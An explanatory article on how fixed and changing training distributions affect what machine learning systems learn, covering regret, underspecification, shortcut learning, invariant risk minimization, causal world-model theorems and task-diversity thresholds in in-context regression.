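# How fixed and changing training distributions shape what AI systems learn

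## Fixed and changing training data

A machine learning system learns from examples, and its training distribution is the set of probabilities with which it encounters different examples or situations during training. Most machine learning theory assumes that this distribution stays fixed throughout training, but in practice it often changes. Developers train language models in stages on quite different material, game-playing agents reach new parts of a game as they improve, and populations of organisms evolve in changing climates.

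The question is whether changing the data during training affects the finished system beyond what varied data would do anyway. It might affect how well the system handles new cases and unfamiliar conditions, what goal an agent ends up pursuing, and how the system behaves once people use it. Change may also do harm, since a network can lose old abilities or some of its capacity to learn new ones. Telling these effects apart requires some definitions from statistics and reinforcement learning.

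### Learning from examples

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a network f that predicts a quantity y from an input x, a common loss is the squared error (f(x) − y)², averaged over examples. At each step the training program draws a small batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights vary. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

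wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇ℓₜ(wₜ)

Here wₜ is the weights at step t, ℓₜ is the loss on that step's batch, and η is the learning rate, which scales the update. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent. In its basic form, it retains nothing from earlier batches except their effect on the weights, so an update can damage anything learned earlier that the current batch does not reinforce.

The standard assumption is that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses this assumption to relate training error, the average loss on the training examples, to generalization error, the expected loss on an endless supply of new examples from the same distribution. Practitioners can't compute generalization error exactly, so they estimate it on examples they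 held back from training.

Training examples are often assumed to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes two ways this assumption can fail. If the examples depend on one another, the training error may approach the true error more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or never reach it. If new data come from a different distribution, the training error estimates the error on the old distribution rather than the new one. Data can be dependent without the distribution changing, as when a camera in an empty corridor records successive frames that are nearly alike.

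### Agents, return and regret

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the correct answers. An agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

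Return is an awkward measure when situations differ, because some of them offer little to anybody. A mouse in a maze where the cheese lies far away will earn a low return even if it runs perfectly. Regret corrects for this. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it, for a policy π in a situation θ, as

regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

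where V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in situation θ, and the maximum runs over all possible policies π′. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when no policy could have done better. Take Murphy's numbers and suppose that the quickest route to the cheese needs 15 steps. A mouse that takes 17 has a regret of about 0.02. A mouse that runs to the wrong corner and stays there has a regret of 0.86. If a wall seals the cheese off entirely, every policy earns nothing and every policy has zero regret, so an impossible maze does not count against the mouse. For a whole distribution of mazes, one averages the regret over them.

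When conditions change during an agent's lifetime, the policy it is compared with has to change too. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey, recommends dynamic regret, which adds up the gap in performance between the agent and the best policy for the conditions at each moment. Comparing an agent with one fixed policy can make it look better than it is, because there may be no fixed policy that does well when conditions keep changing.

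### Stationary and nonstationary training

Let qₜ be the training distribution at step t. Training is stationary if qₜ is the same at every step, and nonstationary if it changes during training.

A fixed image dataset is a simple example of stationary training data. CIFAR-10, for instance, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A program shuffles them and feeds them to a network in batches, over and over. One batch may contain more frogs than the next, but the data is still stationary because the chance of drawing a frog stays the same.

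An agent can change its own training data even when its environment stays fixed, as Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Early in training, an agent acts more or less at random and stays near its starting point. As its policy improves, it gets further and learns from different states. Many agents also contain a component that predicts future return from each state. The correct prediction changes as the policy improves, because the return depends on the policy. This component also usually learns from targets that it has partly computed itself, and those change even if the policy stays the same.

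Developers deliberately change the data a language model is trained on. They first train the model to predict text from a very large and mixed collection. Later they train it on examples of the behaviour they want, and often by reinforcement learning as well. *Temporal Task Diversity* (Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, 2026) lists this staged training as an important case where the usual assumption of a fixed distribution fails, alongside curriculum learning, in which designers deliberately alter the data during training.

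Whether a process counts as changing depends partly on how it is described. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* that one can rewrite an environment whose rewards and dynamics vary over time as a fixed environment with a hidden variable, such as the time itself. For example, a road system looks unstable to one driver when other drivers change their habits, though a full account of everyone on the road might contain no change of rules. This rewriting is useful for proofs, but it does not help a network that is updated only on current data. What such a network learns still depends on which examples it receives and when.

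### How change can vary

Training data can change in its inputs, its answers, or the relation between them. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of each. The light that reaches a self-driving car's cameras changes through the day. Flu becomes a more common diagnosis in cold weather. In finance, the same market figures may come to imply a different share price. The financial change affects old knowledge the most because it makes what the system learned wrong, while a car that learned to drive at noon has not yet learned about dusk.

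*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) provides a way to quantify how fast data changes. It represents the state of the data by a hidden context and defines α as the probability that the context stays the same from one step to the next. At α = 0.99 a context lasts 100 steps on average, and at 0.999 it lasts 1,000. Whether either is fast depends on the learner, since a network with a high learning rate can adapt to changes that are too fast for a network with a lower one.

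The distribution of a data stream may stay fixed for a long time and then change suddenly, or it may change by the same total amount in small steps. Sudden changes are easier to detect than slow drift, which is harder to tell from noise. To follow slow drift, a learner has to average over recent data without relying on outdated data.

How much old knowledge is worth keeping depends heavily on whether the system will need it again. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets the morning rush, the lunchtime lull and the evening rush every day. If it adapts wholly to the morning, it will have to relearn the evening each time. Lesort and colleagues contrast a robot in a building, which eventually sees every room, with an open-ended world where new conditions keep appearing. They also note that most tests of continual learning (learning from changing data without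 starting from scratch) show each condition only once. That makes lost abilities easy to measure, but conditions outside the laboratory rarely appear only once.

A learner may receive a cue about the current condition, such as a task label or an instruction. Without one, it has to infer the condition from its own mistakes, and it may get the evidence only after making choices it cannot undo. Run and Ding insist on judging these cases separately, because an agent that copes with announced changes has shown mainly that it can use the announcement.

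Finally, training distributions change for different reasons. The change may be random, or it may follow a pattern that a learner could exploit, as road traffic varies with the hour and the date. The learner may also cause it. Khetarpal and colleagues call change passive if the agent's actions don't affect it, active if it depends on them, and hybrid if both kinds are present. Other agents can cause change too. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) gives the example of someone locking doors in a labyrinth, a small act that can change which route is best. A designer can also steer the change on purpose, for instance with a program that keeps choosing the mazes in which the agent's regret is highest.

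### Change and variety

A stream that changes usually also contains more. This is the main difficulty in finding out what change does.

Suppose a network has ten tasks to learn. In each task, it must name what appears in photographs of one subject, such as birds, mushrooms or cars. Training lasts 10,000 steps. In the mixed arrangement, every batch contains all ten subjects in equal shares. In the sequential arrangement, the network spends 1,000 steps on birds, the next 1,000 on mushrooms, and so on. By the end, both networks have trained on the same photographs the same number of times, and only the timing differs.

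If the sequential network does better on an eleventh subject than a network that spent all 10,000 steps on birds, the reason could be that its data changed or that it met ten subjects instead of one. Carefully designed studies can have the same confound. If a stream holds M tasks at a time, and R different tasks fill each slot in turn, the learner meets R × M tasks in all, so faster turnover raises the total. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues acknowledge that in their own design, faster change came with greater recent variety. One remedy they propose is to cycle through a fixed pool of tasks, which keeps the data changing but limits its variety.

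A fixed mixture of the same total content is therefore the fairer comparison, but it still differs from the sequential arrangement in task diversity, the number of different tasks in the training distribution at a given moment. The mixed arrangement has ten and the sequential one has one. No stationary arrangement can have one task at a time and ten in total. Cycling helps here too, because the length of each block can be varied. With blocks of 1,000 steps, the network trains for a long time without seeing birds, while with single-step blocks and a low learning rate, ten successive updates add up to almost the same thing as ten updates on mixed batches.

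There is also an ideal learner for which the order would make no difference. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a model by multiplying in the probability that the model gives to each example:

P(model | all examples) ∝ P(model) × P(example 1 | model) × P(example 2 | model) × …

A Bayesian learner multiplies the likelihoods of its observations, and the product is the same in any order. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues observe that such a learner, if its models do not refer to time, could not distinguish a changing stream from a fixed one with the same overall content. Order can matter in gradient descent because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. If a model trains on birds and then on mushrooms, its first update on mushrooms starts from the weights that training on birds produced.

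In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) separate three possible reasons why fixed and changing training data might produce different networks. One is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Another is a decline in plasticity, the network's remaining ability to learn from new data. They add a third, co-observation, meaning that some shared structure may be visible only when the tasks appear together. For example, a feature that would help with both birds and mushrooms may offer no advantage while the network trains on birds alone. If the network never learns that feature, its absence later is not due to forgetting.

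Their design tells these apart by means of four versions of training. Applied to the ten subjects, it would run as follows.

| Version | What the network trains on | What is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | all ten subjects from the start | the final network |
| Incremental joint | at each stage, every subject so far | the final network |
| Ensemble | one subject per stage | a copy from the end of every stage |
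| Plain sequential | one subject per stage | the final network |

The ensemble keeps every earlier copy of the network, so it cannot forget, and its lead over plain sequential training measures forgetting. The gap between joint and incremental joint training measures lost plasticity. Hess and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, between the ensemble and incremental joint training, to co-observation. This attribution is not conclusive, because an ensemble of frozen copies is not quite equivalent to one network that forgets nothing and merges what it learns.

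Training on a mixture of all tasks is not guaranteed to give better results than training on them in sequence. Researchers commonly treat the mixture as the upper limit for sequential training, but Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?* that nobody has rigorously justified this assumption. A few tasks in the mixture might interfere with learning the rest, and a model that learned the tasks separately could avoid some of that interference.

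### Three time scales

The changes described so far happen between training steps, with each weight update building on earlier ones. The data can also change within a single training sequence. For example, the rewarded door may switch from left to right halfway through an agent's episode, or a document may change language in the middle. The weights stay fixed within the sequence, so the network can adjust only by using what has already appeared in its input, which is called in-context learning.

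Change within an episode is independent of change in the training distribution. A program could draw every episode from one fixed distribution in which the door always switches at some random moment. Training would then be stationary, although each episode contained a change. In the ten-subject sequence, the training distribution changes but nothing shifts within a batch. Domain randomization, a common technique in robotics, gives a simulated robot a new floor friction or a new load in each episode, but it usually draws these values from a fixed distribution, which keeps training stationary.

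Conditions can also change after a system is deployed. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes conditions that match those of training, conditions that differ from training but stay fixed, and conditions that keep changing. A difference between the conditions of training and those of use is called a distribution shift. It can expose incompetence or goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. To evaluate a system with frozen weights, Lesort and colleagues measure the final network's performance, but if the system keeps learning during use, they add up its performance along the way, including its mistakes.

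A deployed system can cause the shift itself. For example, a program trained on past records may predict congestion on a network link well until operators use its predictions to reroute traffic and the congestion moves elsewhere.

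## Why a fixed dataset leaves several solutions open

Ordinary training looks for the function with the smallest average loss on the training examples. This is empirical risk minimization, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write as

minimize over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples and ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) is the loss on example i. The formula evaluates f only at the inputs in the dataset, so two functions that agree there get the same score however much they differ elsewhere. Held-out examples narrow the choice, but they come from the same distribution as the dataset, so they can't separate functions that differ only on inputs that distribution rarely produces.

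*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Suppose the counts imply growth of 0.2 a day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both fit. Infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and at less than 5% with the second. The pair a fitting program returns depends on where its search started.

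### Underspecification and shortcuts

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Similarly, the accuracy of ten retinal-scan classifiers varied more on scans from a type of camera that was absent from training.

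Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a related idea, the shortcut, as a decision rule that works on test data like the training data but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task by using shape or, because the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels. It learned location instead, and could only guess once location no longer matched the label.

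Nothing in those pictures marked shape as the intended answer, so the solution the network learned depended on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning process favour one solution over others that fit the data about equally well. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over an image, could not have used location in this way. Training can leave a similar ambiguity about an agent's goals, since pursuing a proxy goal may lead to nearly the same behaviour in training as pursuing the intended one.

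Practical systems also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on it, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

Larger datasets reduce the problem but don't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger classifier that had first trained on a much larger image collection. It was far more accurate on distorted photographs, but its copies still varied about twenty times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones. Later foundation models, which are very large and trained on broad data, seemed to handle unfamiliar conditions much better. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues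 that this success often came from training data that resembled the tests. Broad data is still useful because it leaves fewer situations that are new, but the models' success is then weaker evidence that they learned rules that hold in new situations.

### When the average favours the wrong feature

In the cases above, several solutions tie for the lowest average loss. In other cases, a single solution has the lowest loss but will fail later. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which doing well in training conflicts with behaving as intended in use.

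Suppose a classifier has to tell ducks from hens in 1,000 photographs, 500 of each. Most ducks are on water and most hens are in farmyards, so the background gives the right answer in 95% of the photographs. The bird's shape gives the right answer in 90%, because some photographs are blurred. If the two cues fail independently, the photographs divide as follows.

| | Shape gives the right answer | Shape gives the wrong answer |
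|---|---|---|
| **Background gives the right answer** | 855 | 95 |
| **Background gives the wrong answer** | 45 | 5 |

If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, a classifier that uses only the background has an average loss of 0.05, and one that uses only shape has 0.10, so empirical risk minimization selects the background classifier. Using both cues doesn't lower the loss, because they disagree on 140 photographs and the background is right on 95 of those. The best combined rule therefore follows the background cue whenever the two disagree, and it makes the same 50 mistakes.

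Suppose people then use the classifier on photographs from a city park, where ducks and hens are equally likely to be on grass or by the pond. The classifier relies on the background, so it is now right only 50% of the time. A classifier that relied on shape would still be right 90% of the time. A held-out test set from the original source would not have revealed the problem, because the classifier would have scored 95% on it.

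*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of much the same situation, with colour as the unreliable cue. Colour matched the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in testing. A model trained in the ordinary way reached about 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the test data, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

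Collecting more photographs from the same source would only confirm that the background is the better cue. More data can even make performance worse if the relation between inputs and answers changes after training. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* shows this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. Performance under the new relation can decline once the training set grows beyond a certain size.

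### What several environments add

Suppose the duck and hen photographs came in equal numbers from two countries. The background was right 98% of the time in one and 92% in the other, while shape was right 90% of the time in both. When pooled, these are the same 1,000 photographs as before, and the background is still the better predictor. Separating them by country shows that a watery background makes "duck" 49 times as likely as "hen" in the first country but only 11.5 times as likely in the second, while a duck-like shape makes it 9 times as likely in both. A learner that uses only relations that are the same in both countries can therefore rule out the background.

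Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point out that the usual practice of shuffling all the data together destroys the information about which relations are stable. A stream that delivers one country's photographs and then the other's preserves some of that information in its order, while a shuffled mixture loses it unless each example is labeled with its source. But plain gradient descent has no step that compares the two countries, so the order alone does not guarantee that a network will stop relying on the background.

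Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds such a step. It looks for a way of representing the input such that one and the same classifier, applied to that representation, is the best possible in every environment. This is hard to compute, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Φ is the network, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The number w scales the network's outputs, which makes every prediction more or less confident. If a network trained on the pooled photographs relied on the background, it would give odds of 19 to 1. Those odds are too low for the first country and too high for the second, so changing w would lower the loss in each, and the penalty is above zero. For a network that used only shape, the same odds are right in both countries, so the penalty is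 zero. With a large enough λ, training favors the network that uses shape, even though its average loss is higher.

Another example from Arjovsky and colleagues connects stability with causation. A quantity X₁ causes Y, with random noise of variance σ², and Y in turn causes X₂, with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both is

Y ≈ X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1)

When σ² is 10, X₂ gets a weight of about 0.91, and when σ² is 20, about 0.95. The effect of Y, X₂, therefore predicts Y better than its cause, X₁, does, but the weights vary with the environment. If somebody sets X₂ to a million by hand, Y doesn't change, but the prediction rises above 900,000. The rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in every environment, and changing X₂ by hand doesn't affect its prediction.

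### Why ordinary training proved hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM and seven other methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image collections. Each collection contained several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and they always tested on an environment left out of training. They trained 45,900 networks, and no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation.

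Part of the problem is how developers choose settings such as λ. They normally pick whatever scores best on held-out data from the training environments, which favours networks that rely on the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, how well colour predicts the label varies between environments. With settings chosen this way, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose each method's settings using data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could therefore find the stable feature, but developers could not tell from the training data which settings would make it do so.

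IRM also needs environments that differ in how the images relate to their labels. In the other six collections, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not that relationship. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that IRM still does poorly on real photographs. A newer method in that paper beats ordinary training on them, but with settings chosen on data like the test data.

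IRM also has mathematical weaknesses. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the practical version of IRM can miss stable relations even in very simple problems, and then generalize worse than ordinary training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a predictor that almost satisfies the penalty because it uses the stable features on nearly all the training inputs. On inputs far from those, it behaves exactly like a predictor trained the ordinary way. IRM can also enforce the wrong kind of stability. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) found that IRM did worse than ordinary training on one version of Colored MNIST because IRM's assumption about what stays constant did not match how the data were generated.

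IRM does better when researchers build the environments to expose a shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three collections of text, in three ways each. In two of these ways, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and in testing it always pointed to the wrong answer. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training data, it did 2 to 12 points worse because it gave up a cue that was still useful there. These tests used a frozen language model with only one trainable layer on top. The researchers also knew what the shortcut was, whereas developers outside the laboratory often don't know which shortcut to vary.

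Discarding an unstable feature also loses useful information if the system can identify which environment it is in. A classifier that can identify a photograph as coming from the first country should use the background, which predicts the label correctly in 98% of that country's photographs. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the relation between inputs and labels differs across environments, a predictor that uses information about the environment can outperform one trained in the ordinary way on pooled data.

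### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model records which variables influence which, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes. It can therefore predict the results of intervening in the environment, which correlations alone cannot do.

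The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which does not alter the parts of the environment that its score depends on. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, or the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The agent must do well after any local intervention on any variable, meaning a change that sets or shifts the variable by a fixed rule, and after any random mixture of such changes. It also knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to detect the change itself would need to know at least as much.

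The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Imagine a doctor who guesses whether patients have a fever and scores 1 for each right answer. An observer wants to work out, from these guesses alone, the probability p of fever after drug A. The observer tells the doctor that every patient on a ward received drug A, and that all but a randomly chosen share q also received drug B, which always removes a fever. Each patient's chance of fever is then qp, so the best guess is "fever" if qp is above one half and "no fever" if it is below. If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. Repeating this for patients who did not receive drug A shows whether drug A affects fever. Richens and Everitt prove that a similar procedure can recover all the causal relations among the variables that influence the agent's score, including variables the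 agent never observes.

If the agent is imperfect, the recovered model is less exact. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch anywhere between qp = 0.49 and qp = 0.51, which would put the estimate of p between 0.784 and 0.816. In general, when the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. The recovered model may also miss weak causal links.

Even with unlimited data from one fixed distribution, it is usually impossible to tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X. An agent needs to know which is true to cope with interventions on both, so no training algorithm can produce such an agent from that data without further assumptions or evidence.

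A 2025 extension covers agents that act over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals. It succeeds at every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that its policy determines the probability P of every transition in the environment to within

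√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent that is at least half as successful as the best one (δ = 0.5) must encode that probability to within 0.1 if it can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, and to within 0.01 if it can handle 10,001. The proof uses goals that the agent can reach in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together give an estimate of the transition probabilities. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer may be unable to recover any information about the transition probabilities from such an agent, even a perfect one.

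Neither theorem shows that changing training data is better than varied training data. Both concern the policy of an agent that has finished training, so a broad fixed mixture with enough interventions might teach the same causal model as a stream that presented them one after another. The 2025 result assumes a stationary environment, whose transition probabilities never change, and derives the world model entirely from the variety of goals. The theorems also don't guarantee that training on many environments will produce such a model. Richens and Everitt note that this training gives an agent a reason to learn one, but that it will fail if the data doesn't contain the necessary information.

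### A mixture that moved strengths around

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, directly tested the effect of a richer training mixture. They trained models to predict how eight physical systems develop, including waves, turbulent flows and chemical reactions. Every training set was the same size and drew on the same three settings, which ranged from slow change with a simple starting state to fast change with a complex one. One mixture contained mostly the simple setting, one was balanced, and one contained mostly the complex one. The table gives the average relative error of the predictions (lower is better).

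| Test conditions | Mostly simple | Balanced | Mostly complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three training settings | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| New combinations of familiar speeds and starting states | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| Unfamiliar speed of change | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
| Unfamiliar starting states | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Both unfamiliar | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 |

The mostly complex mixture had a slightly lower average error than the mostly simple one in every row, but errors at unfamiliar speeds stayed high with every mixture. Compared with the balanced mixture, the mostly complex one lowered the error by 9.5% for fast change from complex starting states but raised it by 7.6% for slow change from simple ones. The total amount of data was fixed, so adding complex examples meant removing simple ones, and the models got worse at the cases they saw less often.

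Chu and colleagues also divided each model's error under new conditions by its error under the training conditions. At unfamiliar speeds, this ratio averaged 4.33 with the mostly simple mixture and 4.98 with the mostly complex one. They interpret the increase as a sign that gains on familiar conditions carry over poorly. The models trained on the mostly complex mixture were less robust in relative terms, but their absolute errors at those speeds were slightly lower. All three mixtures stayed fixed during training and none added a new setting, so the experiment did not test the effect of more settings. That effect could matter if general rules emerge only once the number of tasks passes some threshold.

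## When changing tasks push a model from memorising to a general rule

One small regression problem does have such a threshold. A network memorises its training tasks if there are few of them, but learns a rule that also works on new tasks if there are enough. The problem is simple enough that researchers can write down the best possible predictor for each case and check which one a trained network resembles. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues used it to study what happens when the tasks change during training, in what is probably the most direct controlled comparison of fixed and changing training data so far.

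### In-context linear regression

A task in this problem is a hidden vector t of D numbers. Given a task, a program generates a sequence of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. Each input x is a random vector of D numbers, and

y = t·x + noise

Here t·x is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the noise has variance σ². The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It predicts each y from the current x and all the pairs before it. The sequence doesn't include t, so the network has to infer it in context. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions.

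Before training, the program draws M tasks from a standard normal distribution, in which every entry of t has mean 0 and variance 1. For each training sequence, it picks one of the M tasks at random and generates new inputs and new noise, so the same tasks recur throughout training even though every sequence is new.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared trained networks with two reference predictors. One is the best possible if only the M training tasks can occur. It estimates t by a weighted average of them:

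t̂ = Σₘ wₘtₘ / Σₘ wₘ, where wₘ = exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

A task gets a large weight if it fits the pairs so far. This is the specialised predictor. The other is the best possible if any vector from the normal distribution can occur, and it turns out to be ridge regression:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula does not include any of the training tasks.

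With D = 1, a task is just the slope of a line. Suppose σ² = 0.25, training used two slopes, 1 and −1, and a new sequence begins with the pair (1, 1). The specialised predictor gives slope −1 a weight of exp(−8), or about 0.0003, so after one example its estimate of the slope is 0.999, which is nearly perfect. In one dimension, ridge regression divides Σxy by Σx² + σ², so its estimate is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

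Suppose a sequence has slope 0.5, which never occurred in training, and its first two pairs are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). Slope 1 misses these outputs by 0.5 and 1, while slope −1 misses them by 1.5 and 3. The specialised predictor therefore puts nearly all its weight on slope 1, and its estimate is 1. Ridge estimates 2.5/5.25, or 0.48. At x = 3, where the correct output is 1.5, the specialised predictor gives 3 and ridge gives 1.43. Further pairs bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.5, but they only increase the specialised predictor's weight on slope 1.

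### The threshold in fixed training

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on sequences of 16 pairs in eight dimensions. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the specialised predictor, so they did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge. The specialised predictor also approaches ridge as the number of tasks grows, because thousands of stored vectors begin to cover the possible tasks, but the transformers did so with far fewer tasks.

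To find where the behaviour changes, Raventós and colleagues trained the networks on more sequences from the same M tasks. At lower values of M, the extra training led to more memorising. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and extra training brought the networks closer to ridge even though the specialised predictor would have had a lower training loss. This point is the task diversity threshold. For a smaller, four-layer model, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

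The threshold rose only moderately with the problem's dimension, from roughly 16,000 tasks in eight dimensions to 33,000 in 16 and 66,000 in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with dimension, so the networks were not succeeding just because every new task lay close to an old one. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, lowered the threshold, while making the small model deeper or wider raised it.

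These numbers are specific to their set-ups. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used two-layer transformers and less noise. Their fully trained models matched the specialised predictor when trained on up to 128 tasks, and ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a similar switch when task diversity is defined differently, so the number of tasks is not the only kind of diversity that matters.

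### Why a network would settle for a higher loss

It is odd that training should produce ridge at all, since the specialised predictor always has the lower loss on the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues found that with intermediate numbers of tasks, networks first approached ridge and then left it for the specialised solution. They explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the cost of a solution after n examples is roughly

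loss × n + complexity × log n

and the solution with the lowest cost wins. Complexity here is a kind of effective parameter count. A solution that stores many tasks is more complex than ridge, so ridge can win early on, but the loss term grows faster and eventually decides the matter. Suppose the specialised solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its complexity higher by 10. It overtakes ridge after about 9,100 examples. If there are more tasks and its loss advantage shrinks to 0.001, it needs about 117,000.

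On this account, networks should always switch from ridge to memorising eventually, which doesn't fit the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Carroll and colleagues leave this question open. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute part of the original finding. In a simpler problem, where a network estimates the mix of balls in an urn, they found that networks slowly moved towards memorising even with many tasks. The time this took grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The apparent threshold may therefore partly reflect how long researchers train their networks.

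In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026), Turnbull and Simon question whether the two solutions really compete. They write the specialised predictor as a sum of polynomial terms. The simple terms depend only on the mean and spread of the training tasks, and together they come close to ridge. The more complicated terms depend on finer statistics and encode the individual tasks. The learners they analyse pick up the simple terms first, so in their view the general rule is a partly learned version of the memorising solution.

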